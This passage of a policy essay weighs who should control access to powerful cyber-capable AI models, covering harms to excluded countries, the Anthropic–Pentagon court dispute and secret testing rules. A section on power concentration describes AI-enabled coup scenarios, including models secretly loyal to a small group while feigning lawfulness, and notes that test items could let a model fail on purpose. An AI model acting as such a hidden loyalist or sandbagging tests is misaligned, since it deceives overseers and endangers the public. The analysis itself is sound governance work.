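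Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, review by a judge and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Tillipman would leave secret information about threats with the NSA but have CAISI publish the general standard. Developers could then see what they had to meet, and accredited outside assessors could do much of the testing.

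Under a law of this kind, Commerce could still have suspended Fable on the evening of 12 June, but it would have had to tell Anthropic what was wrong, and a judge could have asked why models that performed the same tasks were still on sale. When the White House called OpenAI two weeks later, the company would have known what could happen if it refused.

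## What is owed to people and countries left out

When a bank in New York searches its systems with Mythos, some of the flaws it finds are in software that a bank in Frankfurt also runs. The New York bank can protect itself at once, but the Frankfurt bank stays exposed until someone warns it or the software's maker releases a fix. Many European institutions were in this position in the spring of 2026, and none in Europe could see Mythos's findings. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank (ECB) demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems Europeans rely on daily.

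### How exclusion does harm

When members of a programme repair their systems, organisations left out can end up worse off than before, because criminals who find one target too difficult often try another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals try to break into each of ten hospitals ten times a year, and that one attempt in five succeeds. Each hospital suffers two break-ins a year. Five of the hospitals then get a restricted model and use it to repair enough flaws that only one attempt in twenty on them succeeds. If the criminals redirect four fifths of those attempts to the other five hospitals, each hospital without the model faces 18 attempts and suffers 3.6 break-ins. Total break-ins fall only from 20 to 18.5, and the hospitals left out are worse off than if nobody had the model.

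Security patches can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was wrong with it. An organisation that learns of a flaw only when the patch is released has to install the patch before attackers work out the flaw.

Exclusion can therefore harm those left out, but it doesn't always. For example, a hostile state that wants to disable a particular power grid won't switch to another country's grid just because the first is harder to attack.

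### Which countries got access

On 21 April Reuters reported that Anthropic would soon give European banks access to Mythos, perhaps within days (CNA, *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*). Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called that day for all institutions to have it. By mid-May the banks were still waiting, and Payment Expert (2026), a trade news site, reported that the US government had intervened on national security grounds. Anthropic also resisted wider distribution, arguing that it would make the model itself a weapon, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*.

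The few banks in Britain with access were mainly the local operations of American lenders, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same.

The New York Times reported that a member of a Chinese think tank made a similar request to Anthropic at a conference in Singapore in April, and that the company refused. American officials were almost certain that Beijing had approved the request. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied any connection with the government.

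The June expansion of Project Glasswing went to countries friendly to the United States. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list of fourteen, including France, Germany, Japan and India. None is in Africa or Latin America, although Anthropic said most of the new partners also provide critical infrastructure to other countries.

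Ten days later the export control directive barred all foreigners. Even after Commerce lifted it, foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was offered access in late May but got Mythos 5 only in September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which neither ENISA nor Britain's AISI received, although AISI had been one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original model.

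### The push for national models

BNP Paribas, the largest bank in the eurozone, and several other institutions are helping the French company Mistral develop a model for finding software flaws. Mistral argues, in part, that a somewhat weaker European model is better than none. This is correct, since every flaw a bank repairs is one fewer for attackers to use. But Frank Elderson of the ECB warned that if attackers obtain a model like Mythos, defenders without one will be structurally behind. A weaker model would only narrow that gap. When The Next Web described the project, nobody had independently shown what Mistral's model could do.

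The June directive gave other countries another reason to want their own models. It affected ordinary businesses as well as banks. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over the loss of access, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. RUSI concludes that even allies can lose access to a frontier model overnight. In Britain, defence companies including BAE Systems and Babcock have joined a coalition to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Harriet Rees, the finance ministry's AI champion, wants the country to build models and computing infrastructure so that it does not depend entirely on American technology. In India, Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* also connects the American controls with the debate about AI sovereignty.

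RUSI doubts that any of these countries will become fully independent. The projects may still be worthwhile as insurance, because a country with a fairly good model of its own loses less when an ally withdraws a better one. But supporters of exclusion should consider that a restriction meant to limit who has a capability can persuade more countries to build it. Each new national model with strong hacking abilities is another one that someone could steal or misuse, and some governments will guard theirs less carefully than Anthropic does.

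### What states and developers owe to foreigners

A hospital in an allied country and the power grid of a rival state both run software with flaws that Mythos could find, and neither has access to the model.

Many philosophers believe that people have special duties to those with whom they share a relationship, such as family or citizenship. Samuel Scheffler defends these associative duties in *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997). A government that puts its own citizens' safety first can appeal to them, and American officials have defended the June restrictions in a similar spirit. Seth (2026) reports in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the restrictions were designed to keep infrastructure safe.

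Robert Goodin explains the preference for compatriots differently in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988). He thinks that everyone has duties to everyone, and that states are a way of dividing up those duties, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. If a state cannot protect its people, everyone else becomes responsible for them.

On either account, the US government may help American hospitals before the allied one while places in a programme are scarce. But this priority gives the government no reason to refuse the allied hospital once American hospitals have the help they need, or if the allied hospital could get help without making them worse off. The priority also does not entitle a government to harm foreigners, so a policy that diverts attacks to the allied hospital needs a stronger defence than one that merely leaves it no better off.

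Associative duties give the United States no reason to protect the grid of the rival, which has a capable government of its own. Goodin's view does give it a reason to help a poor country that could not defend its grid alone. Neither view fits Anthropic very well, because a company has no citizens and sells to people all over the world.

A different principle is that whoever creates a risk owes protection to everyone who bears it. The legal scholar George Fletcher argues in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that people should be able to recover damages when someone injures them by imposing a much greater risk than they impose in return. He was writing about compensation after an accident, but it would be odd if someone who had to compensate people for an injury had no duty to try to prevent it.

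On this principle, the allied hospital has a strong claim against Anthropic, since it has exposed Anthropic to no comparable danger. So does the rival's grid, because nationality makes no difference to who bears the risk. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a change in hacking that poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*), and he did not mention China's own hacking. But his worry is reasonable, since the NSA has used Mythos.

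It is less clear who created the risk. The software's maker wrote the flaw, an attacker would have to exploit it, and a rival developer would soon have built a similar model. If Epoch AI is right that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at building exploits, Anthropic mainly made the danger arrive that much sooner. Its duty to protect people would then be most urgent in those first months, when access was most limited. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but it had only about 200 partners at the time.

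Duties can also depend on what countries do for one another. Andrea Sangiovanni argues in *Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State* (2007) that people owe especially demanding duties of equality to those who help sustain the institutions they all depend on. He is mainly concerned with fellow citizens, but allies also sustain a common defence by sharing intelligence and warning each other of attacks. This gives the allied hospital a good claim, and it roughly fits the list of countries in the June expansion. It does not fit AISI's treatment in September, because AISI had given Anthropic and the public some of the best early evidence about Mythos and, on grounds of reciprocity, should have been among the first to receive the next version.

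Reciprocity gives little reason to protect the rival's grid. According to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, China forbids people who discover software flaws from disclosing them to foreign entities. A government that stops its researchers from warning American hospitals can hardly complain when Americans do not warn its power companies. But the patients who depend on that grid did not write the rule, and they would suffer most in a blackout. Reciprocity is also harsh on poor countries, which may have little to offer in exchange for protection.

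Those who create a risk have a duty not to leave others bearing it. This duty is the best basis for deciding who is owed help, because people can't choose their government's alliances. Reciprocity is more useful for deciding what kind of help to give, since a government's past conduct is evidence of what it will do with a dangerous tool.

### When a rival's defenders share with its attackers

The most serious argument for exclusion is that a tool given to a rival's defenders will also reach its attackers. Microsoft has faced this risk with its Active Protections Program, which gives security companies around the world early details of flaws in Microsoft products so that they can protect their customers sooner. At least a dozen Chinese members used to learn of fixes at least 24 hours before the public. In 2012 Microsoft accused one Chinese member of leaking details of a major Windows flaw,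 and in 2021 it suspected at least two more of leaks that led to a global hacking campaign, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

In 2025 hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers and investigated whether a member of its programme had leaked the flaws. It did not publish a finding, and a spokesman said there were several theories about the cause.

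Even an honest Chinese company would have trouble keeping such information from the state. Since 2021 Chinese law has required anyone who identifies a flaw to report it to a ministry within 48 hours. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* reports that the flaws then reach state-sponsored hackers, citing the Atlantic Council investigation *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). If the operator of a Chinese power grid had Mythos, it would have to report every flaw the model found, including flaws in software that American hospitals use.

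This is a good reason to keep the model from the rival's grid, but not from a French bank or Legion's staff in Canada, who are under no such law. Anthropic's worry about wider distribution applies to them, but it applies equally to another American bank, so it supports limiting access to a few users, not choosing them by nationality. The case for excluding the rival will also weaken once China has a comparable model. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports predictions that this would happen between the end of 2026 and February 2027.

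### Sharing protection without the model

A developer can protect people without letting them use its model. The simplest way is to find flaws in widely used software and have its maker send the repair to everyone at once. The allied hospital and the rival's grid would both benefit if they used that software, and the rival's hackers would learn no more than they could from any public update. Microsoft adopted a similar compromise in 2025. Companies in countries with mandatory reporting no longer get code that demonstrates a flaw, but still get a written description when the repair comes out.

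Public patches work only if people install them quickly, which hospitals and power companies often cannot do without interrupting a service. ENISA told S&P Global that existing ways of disclosing flaws and distributing patches could become "structurally inadequate" in the face of Mythos. Developers should therefore pay for testing and installing patches abroad, as well as for finding flaws. Anthropic says it intends to shift its support in this direction.

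Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, on the threats Mythos poses to banks. A warning like this can persuade a bank's directors to spend more on security, but the bank's engineers won't learn from it which code to change.

A private warning to the company that makes the software can be that specific, and for most companies it is the right approach. It is riskier if the company is Chinese. If the company needed 30 days to write a patch, the ministry would know about the flaw for at least 28 of those days while foreign customers remained exposed. A developer could shorten this period by sending a tested patch with the warning, or refuse to warn in advance if the flaw also affected many systems elsewhere.

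Scanning as a service suits the allied hospital better than either. Anthropic already sells Claude Security, which uses its publicly available models to scan code and suggest repairs, and it runs scans with Mythos 5 for some business customers. Hospitals buy most of their software, so the developer should scan the suppliers' code first and then whatever the hospital has written itself. The operator of the rival's grid would probably refuse a scan, because it would have to show an American company exactly how the grid works. Microsoft once let Chinese officials inspect its source code at special centres, but nobody had visited one since 2019, and Microsoft has now closed them.

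Scanning still leaves the hospital dependent on a foreign company whose government may order it to stop. An order like the June directive could arrive after a scan finds a dangerous flaw but before the hospital receives the report, and withholding that report would protect nobody. The Commerce Department could prevent this by exempting warnings and repairs from any future order, since a hospital can use both without access to the model.

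## Who has the right to decide

In 2026 Anthropic, the Commerce Department and, reportedly, White House officials each decided who could use frontier models. Even if every decision had been wise, someone who lost access could still ask what right the decision-makers had to make it. The same question would arise if Congress gave the job to an independent agency or governments gave it to an international body.

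### Theories of authority

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argues that you should normally accept someone's authority if you would act on your own good reasons better by following their directions than by deciding for yourself. A hospital, for example, has good reason to fix its most dangerous software flaws first. If a security agency can identify them and the hospital can't, the hospital does better by following the agency's instructions.

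Raz adds that an authority should base its directions on reasons that apply to the people who must follow them. An official who blocked a model to settle a score with its developer would fail this test. Raz also holds that authority varies from person to person. He thinks an expert pharmacologist may not have to defer to the government about the safety of drugs, and a developer could claim the same exemption for its own models.

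Democratic theorists care more about who chose the decision-maker. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that the fair way to settle public questions is to give each person an equal say, because people disagree about justice and everyone's judgement leans towards their own interests. Someone who overrides the result treats their own judgement as worth more than their fellow citizens'. But Christiano also argues that a majority loses its authority if it takes away people's basic liberties or their equal say.

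In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time. He calls this domination, even if the master never interferes. In his view, power stops being arbitrary when the people under it can force it to serve their interests. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he offers a rough test, which is whether people can regard an unwelcome decision as tough luck rather than a sign of someone's ill will. A developer could see failing a published safety test as tough luck, but not losing its licence after quarrelling with an official.

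A skilled and well-meaning company could meet Raz's standard and still have no right to decide on Christiano's or Pettit's.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, an AI developer and the U.S. executive branch publicly disputed which of them could set limits on a model's use. Most of the facts here come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

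American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human deciding. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

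On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but gave Anthropic three days to comply. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

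Hegseth formalized the designation in early March under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
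| Was Anthropic a risk? | No | Yes, because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks |
| Did officials retaliate against its speech? | Yes | No, they acted because of the contract dispute |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | Court set aside the designation and the wider bans | Court upheld the designation, 2–1 |

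The wording of the two laws explains why the courts disagreed about the risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on that point and no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". They held that the broader law depends on what a supplier does to its product, regardless of its motives. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a model the Pentagon was already running. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

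The courts' disagreement about speech is harder to explain. The appeals court noted that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and kept negotiating. In California, Judge Rita Lin relied on the Pentagon's own four-page risk assessment, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Two days after the assessment's date, its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which would be odd if he suspected the company of sabotage. The contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop a defence contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. Lin's explanation fits the evidence better for those wider bans.

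Lin's injunction stands, but the designation that the appeals court upheld still bars Claude from Pentagon work, including work by contractors. The rest of the federal government may use Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse, as Foretek reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). As of 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases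 since 2018.

### Whether a company may limit a government's use

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the argument more calmly. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. Christiano's theory gives this some support, because voters elected the president and Congress but not Amodei.

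But a supplier that refuses to take part in something doesn't forbid others from doing it. The American Medical Association tells doctors not to take part in executions, which are lawful in many states, and those states have to find other people to carry them out. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to one.

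Anthropic's two limits have different justifications. On autonomous weapons, it gave a technical opinion about how its own model fails, and on Raz's view its knowledge is a good reason to listen to it. On surveillance, it mainly argued that the law is out of date. Anthropic has no special standing to decide that for the country, so its refusal rests on the ordinary freedom not to help with something one thinks is wrong.

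Thayer's worry would be justified if the company wanted to rule on each operation as it happened. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. That would be dangerous in a battle. A limit agreed in the contract is much safer, because commanders know in advance what they can't use the model for and can plan around it. Anthropic also could not have cut them off during an operation, because it could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor shut down a model the Pentagon was running. Its limits therefore depended on the Pentagon keeping its word.

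The answer would change if only one company had a model the country needed to defend itself. That company's refusal to supply it would then decide the policy for everyone, and citizens would depend on the company's goodwill in the way Pettit objects to. Congress could reasonably require such a company to supply the government, as long as the company was paid and could take its objections to a judge. Anthropic was not in that position, since OpenAI replaced it the same day.

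### Whether a government may punish a refusal

Like any customer, the government may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, and Lin wrote that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI supplier. The government may also need to act quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, when the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. The same court later accepted that the Pentagon could drop Claude entirely instead of reviewing every system that used it.

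These are good reasons to remove Claude from military systems, but they do not explain why the Treasury had to stop using it, or why a company that makes tank parts should stop using it to write advertisements. Measures like these mainly make a supplier lose business for refusing, and other suppliers will notice.

The appeals judges doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic much, since its reported value had risen above $900 billion. On Pettit's view, officials' freedom to use the power as they like is itself part of the wrong, even if the company loses little. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that the majority's reading of the law could cover any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that officials could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions they dislike, even lawful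 ones applied in good faith. A small supplier would probably not survive a designation long enough to win in court, so it has reason to keep officials happy even if they never threaten it.

A government that believes a supplier is dangerous should have to show that the supplier would be dangerous even if it had said nothing in public. The Pentagon could not do this in court in California, where its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

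### The developer and the executive branch

The dispute was about what a government may do with a model. The decision about who else may have a model affects far more people, including many who have no dealings with the company or the Pentagon.

When speed and technical knowledge matter most, developers have the best claim to decide. Anthropic's staff knew what Mythos could do before any outsider did, and they held it back without waiting for an order. But technical knowledge is not enough to judge what a hospital loses without the model, and the company also has a financial interest in selling it.

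Users also depend on a developer's goodwill in ways they may not notice. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it told users when their requests were passed to an older model, unless it suspected them of distillation (training a smaller model on Fable 5's answers). *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (Stimson Center, 2026) reports that researchers objected, and that two days later Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too. Defenders of the companies can fairly say that a market is working as it should when customers who dislike a rule can complain or leave, as they can with a writing tool that has five good competitors. But those options do not help a patient whose hospital never got access, or a customer who needs an ability that only one or two companies sell.

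The executive branch has intelligence that companies lack, and voters can remove a president. If officials learn that a foreign agency has found a way around a model's safeguards, the developer would do better to follow their instructions than its own judgement. However, an election gives a president only the powers of the office, and Congress has never given the president a general power to approve AI models. The June directive relied on export control law for its authority. The Stimson Center notes that the directive followed Anthropic's public clash with the Pentagon, and argues that officials can use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies as well as to protect the public.

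Supporters of executive control answer that Congress is slow and that courts can correct abuses. The Pentagon case only partly supports this. Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her within weeks, but the final ruling didn't come until the end of August. The appeals court's decision then showed how much discretion a broadly written law gives officials. Judicial review protects people better when the law gives judges specific standards to apply.

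### An independent agency or an international body

Congress could write a law restricting dangerous AI models and have an independent agency apply it. Elected representatives would decide which dangers justify a restriction, and the agency's staff would have the expertise to judge individual models. A company that failed a published test could see the result as unfortunate but fair, particularly if its competitors had to take the same test.

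An agency might be slow, and it might come to serve the companies it regulates, because they employ most of the experts and can offer its staff better jobs. Its independence could also be fragile. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law that created it allows removal only for specified kinds of misconduct or neglect. But the White House can also come to serve these companies, and people are less likely to find out. If a law requires the agency to publish its standards and reasons, a judge can check a decision against them even after a president has replaced the people who made it. Britain's AISI is part of a ministry, not an independent agency, but its tests show that a public body can attract people able to assess frontier models.

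Even a perfect American agency would answer only to Americans. A German bank or an Indian hospital bears the risks of American models but has no vote in the United States, so anyone who thinks everyone affected should have a say has a reason to prefer an international body. The United States proposed such a body for nuclear energy in 1946. Under its proposal, the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was in place.

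The same distrust would be an obstacle today. China and the United States would each suspect the other of cheating, and a body that neither obeyed could not protect anyone. It would not be very democratic either, since many of its member governments would not have been freely elected. A smaller role is more realistic. The International Atomic Energy Agency does not decide which countries may have reactors, but its inspectors check whether governments are diverting nuclear material to weapons. An AI body could agree on a common test for models' hacking ability and inspect how countries guard model weights, though a copied file is much easier to hide than uranium.

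A national agency created by statute has the best claim to make lasting rules, because it can combine knowledge with a mandate from voters and limits that a court can enforce. Until such an agency exists, developers have to decide what to hold back. A president also needs some power to act in an emergency. Both powers should be temporary. An international body could help with risks that cross borders, but for now it has little prospect of governing releases.

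### Misuse by many and abuse by few

Most security rules are meant to keep dangerous models from the many people who might misuse them. But restricting a model also gives the few people who still have access an advantage over everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the most extreme danger of this, which is that a small group could use AI to seize power.

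People who seize power have always needed a great deal of help. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that a government can't harm its people too badly if its soldiers and police come from among them, and that soldiers can refuse orders. Advanced AI could remove this protection:

1. A company's leaders, or a head of state and a few officials, gain sole access to a model that is much better than any other at hacking, planning, persuasion or designing weapons.
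2. They run many copies of it, which do work that once needed thousands of people, any of whom might have refused or raised the alarm.
3. Nobody outside the group has a comparable model with which to detect the plan or defend against it.
4. The group uses its advantage to take control of the government, perhaps through the armed forces' own AI systems.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways to carry out the last step, including cyberattacks and instructions that insiders hide in military systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives the example of a company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted use of the company's next model.

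A group could also train a model to be secretly loyal to it. In a passage from *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Davidson and his colleagues say such a model would act like a human spy, pretending to serve the law while advancing the group's interests. A few such models could corrupt a whole AI workforce if developers built other systems from them.

There is good reason to think a coup carried out with AI is unlikely soon. Armies still consist mostly of people, and a model that can break into a company's network cannot arrest a parliament. This reason becomes weaker as armed forces automate. Anthropic refused to support lethal autonomous warfare because it thought Claude was unreliable, but keeping a human in charge of killing also means that someone can refuse an unlawful order.

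Competition also makes exclusive access hard to keep. GPT-5.5 rivaled Mythos Preview within weeks, so neither company could have counted on having the only such model. But a company's lead might grow if its models greatly speed up its own research, and outsiders might not notice if it kept the best models for internal use.

Giving more organisations full control of a dangerous model makes it harder for any one of them to seize power, but it increases the risk of misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each organisation with full control has a 2% chance of trying to seize power and a 0.1% chance of letting the model leak to someone who causes a catastrophe. A sole holder who tries to seize power succeeds, but if there are several holders, most of them would have to conspire. The total risk is about 2.1% with one holder. It falls to about 0.5% with five, nearly all of it from leaks, and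 rises to about 9.5% with 100, so in this example a few holders are safer than one or many.

The calculation assumes that the holders are independent. Five agencies that take orders from the same president are closer to one holder than to five. Anthropic's roughly 200 Glasswing partners are not independent holders, because Anthropic can cut off their access. They spread its defensive advantage more widely, but they would offer little protection against a group that controlled Anthropic. Rival developers with their own models offer better protection, as long as the government does not direct them all.

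The Stimson Center also worries about concentration of power, mostly the ordinary kind in which a few companies and agencies decide who benefits from AI and what answers people receive. It accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but wants governments to put more of their effort into making computer systems harder to attack. Stronger defences would reduce the danger from criminals without giving anyone control over access. They would also make it harder for a small group with a powerful model to break into everyone else's systems.

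### Rules for use behind closed doors

Most of the American rules apply when a developer plans to let someone else use its model. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases (Toh, 2026, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*). Under Executive Order 14409, for example, a model that a developer kept for its own staff would never go through the 30-day review. The government's own use needs rules too, since the NSA has used Mythos and also judges models under the order.

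A developer could require two people to approve any unrestricted use of its strongest model, and let outsiders test the model for hidden loyalties before staff rely on it. Neither measure would slow ordinary customers, so both are worth adopting even if the chance of a coup is very small. Government agencies should follow the same rules, and someone outside the chain of command should be able to check that they do.

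Congress also needs to decide the question that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over, whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's contract limited surveillance only while the Pentagon was using Claude, so officials could escape the limit by changing suppliers. A law against such surveillance would apply whichever model they used.

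## Whether security rules may themselves be secret

The White House finished its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but has refused to publish it. Most people therefore cannot read it, argue about it or vote against the politicians responsible for it, all of which anyone can do with a statute.

### The case against secret rules

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for hidden plans in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). If a plan affects other people's rights and can succeed only in secret, because everyone would oppose it if they knew, it is unjust. One of his examples is a large state that plans to absorb a small neighbour whose land divides its own. If the large state announced this policy, other small states would unite against it. Kant did not think passing the test proves a plan just, since a ruler powerful enough to ignore opposition can announce an unjust plan and still carry it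 out.

The test allows some secrets. If the police announced the address of tomorrow's raid, the suspects would flee, but this would not show that raids are unjust. The police can still tell the public that they carry out raids, and under what rules.

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagines a king called Rex who writes a legal code and keeps it a state secret. Rex's subjects resent having their cases decided by rules they cannot know. Fuller accepts that few people ever read the law, but he argues that those few can guide everyone else and criticise bad rules. If nobody can read the law, nothing stops officials from ignoring it. Likewise, a developer that has never seen the government's rules for AI models cannot tell whether officials followed them.

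The publicity condition requires that rules binding people be capable of being publicly known and defended. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls requires principles of justice to meet this condition. In his ideal society, each person knows the principles and knows that everyone else does, so people can appeal to them when they disagree. A bank that wants early access to a model cannot appeal to a framework that only the developer and the government have read. But Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, and his argument does not require officials to publish every test they use.

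Sissela Bok argues in *Secrets* (1982) that officials who want secrecy have to justify it, because secrecy combined with power over others is dangerous. She thinks people need no such justification for keeping a diary private. Bok also warns that secrecy harms the judgement of the people who keep the secret, because they hear less criticism. On her view, the White House has to explain why the framework should stay secret, and critics don't have to justify wanting to read it.

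### When a secret can be legitimate

Some rules work only if part of them is hidden. Drivers slow down because any car might be an unmarked police car, and publishing a list of those cars' number plates would remove the deterrent. The political theorist Dennis Thompson accepts such secrets in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), but only if the government openly decides to keep them. Citizens can debate whether the police should use unmarked cars without knowing which cars they are. Officials can also keep something secret for a limited time and let the public judge it afterwards.

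Rahul Sagar doubts that this is enough. The public can decide in open debate whether officials may keep a certain kind of secret, but it cannot check whether they use that permission honestly, because the evidence is part of the secret. Members of Congress or judges can review the secrets on the public's behalf, but they often depend on officials to tell them what exists. Even if they see everything, citizens cannot tell how well they judged it. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Sagar concludes that democracies must rely partly on leaks, which he considers an unreliable check because leakers have motives of their own.

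Thompson's condition is still worth imposing, because a secret is worse when nobody has openly agreed to it. Sagar's doubt is a reason to keep as little secret as possible.

### The layers of a rule

A security rule for AI has at least seven layers, and officials can hide some of them while publishing the rest.

| Layer | What disclosure would give an attacker | What concealment stops people from doing |
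|---|---|---|
| That the rule exists | Almost nothing | Objecting to it at all |
| Whom it binds | Very little | Preparing for it, or asking why others are exempt |
| The threshold | A rough idea of what officials consider dangerous | Predicting whether a model will need review |
| The test items | Methods of attack, and tasks a model could learn to fail on purpose | Checking whether the test is any good |
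| Procedure and time limits | Very little, apart from where the government keeps the model | Holding officials to a deadline, or appealing |
| Each decision | The names of models and partners worth hacking | Noticing mistakes or favouritism |
| The reasons | Sometimes a working jailbreak | Correcting an error, or fixing the problem |

The case for secrecy is strong only for the test items and some of the reasons for restricting a model. Officials who restrict a model because of a jailbreak should not publish the jailbreak, but they can describe it to the developer and give the public a summary.

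It is harder to say whether individual decisions should be public. If the government announced that a model had crossed its threshold, thieves would learn that the weights were worth stealing. But developers often disclose this information themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it was already public that the model had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. Criminals might also try to reach a restricted model through a poorly defended partner, so a small water company could reasonably ask officials not to name it as a partner. Apple and Google have little reason to ask for the same secrecy, since Anthropic named them as partners in April.

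The threshold has a precedent. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that American export controls have for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption key length or computer performance. Companies could work out their obligations while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

### What is known about the August framework

Nearly everything the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people who described it to Axios. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a risk to national security, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor the risk. While the government reviews a model, the developer must limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and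 no single office is in charge.

One source told Axios that the government's definition of a covered model amounts to telling companies "you know what I mean". The NSA's classified threshold may be more precise. But if the source is right, the framework itself gives developers very little guidance, and its secrecy hides how vague it is.

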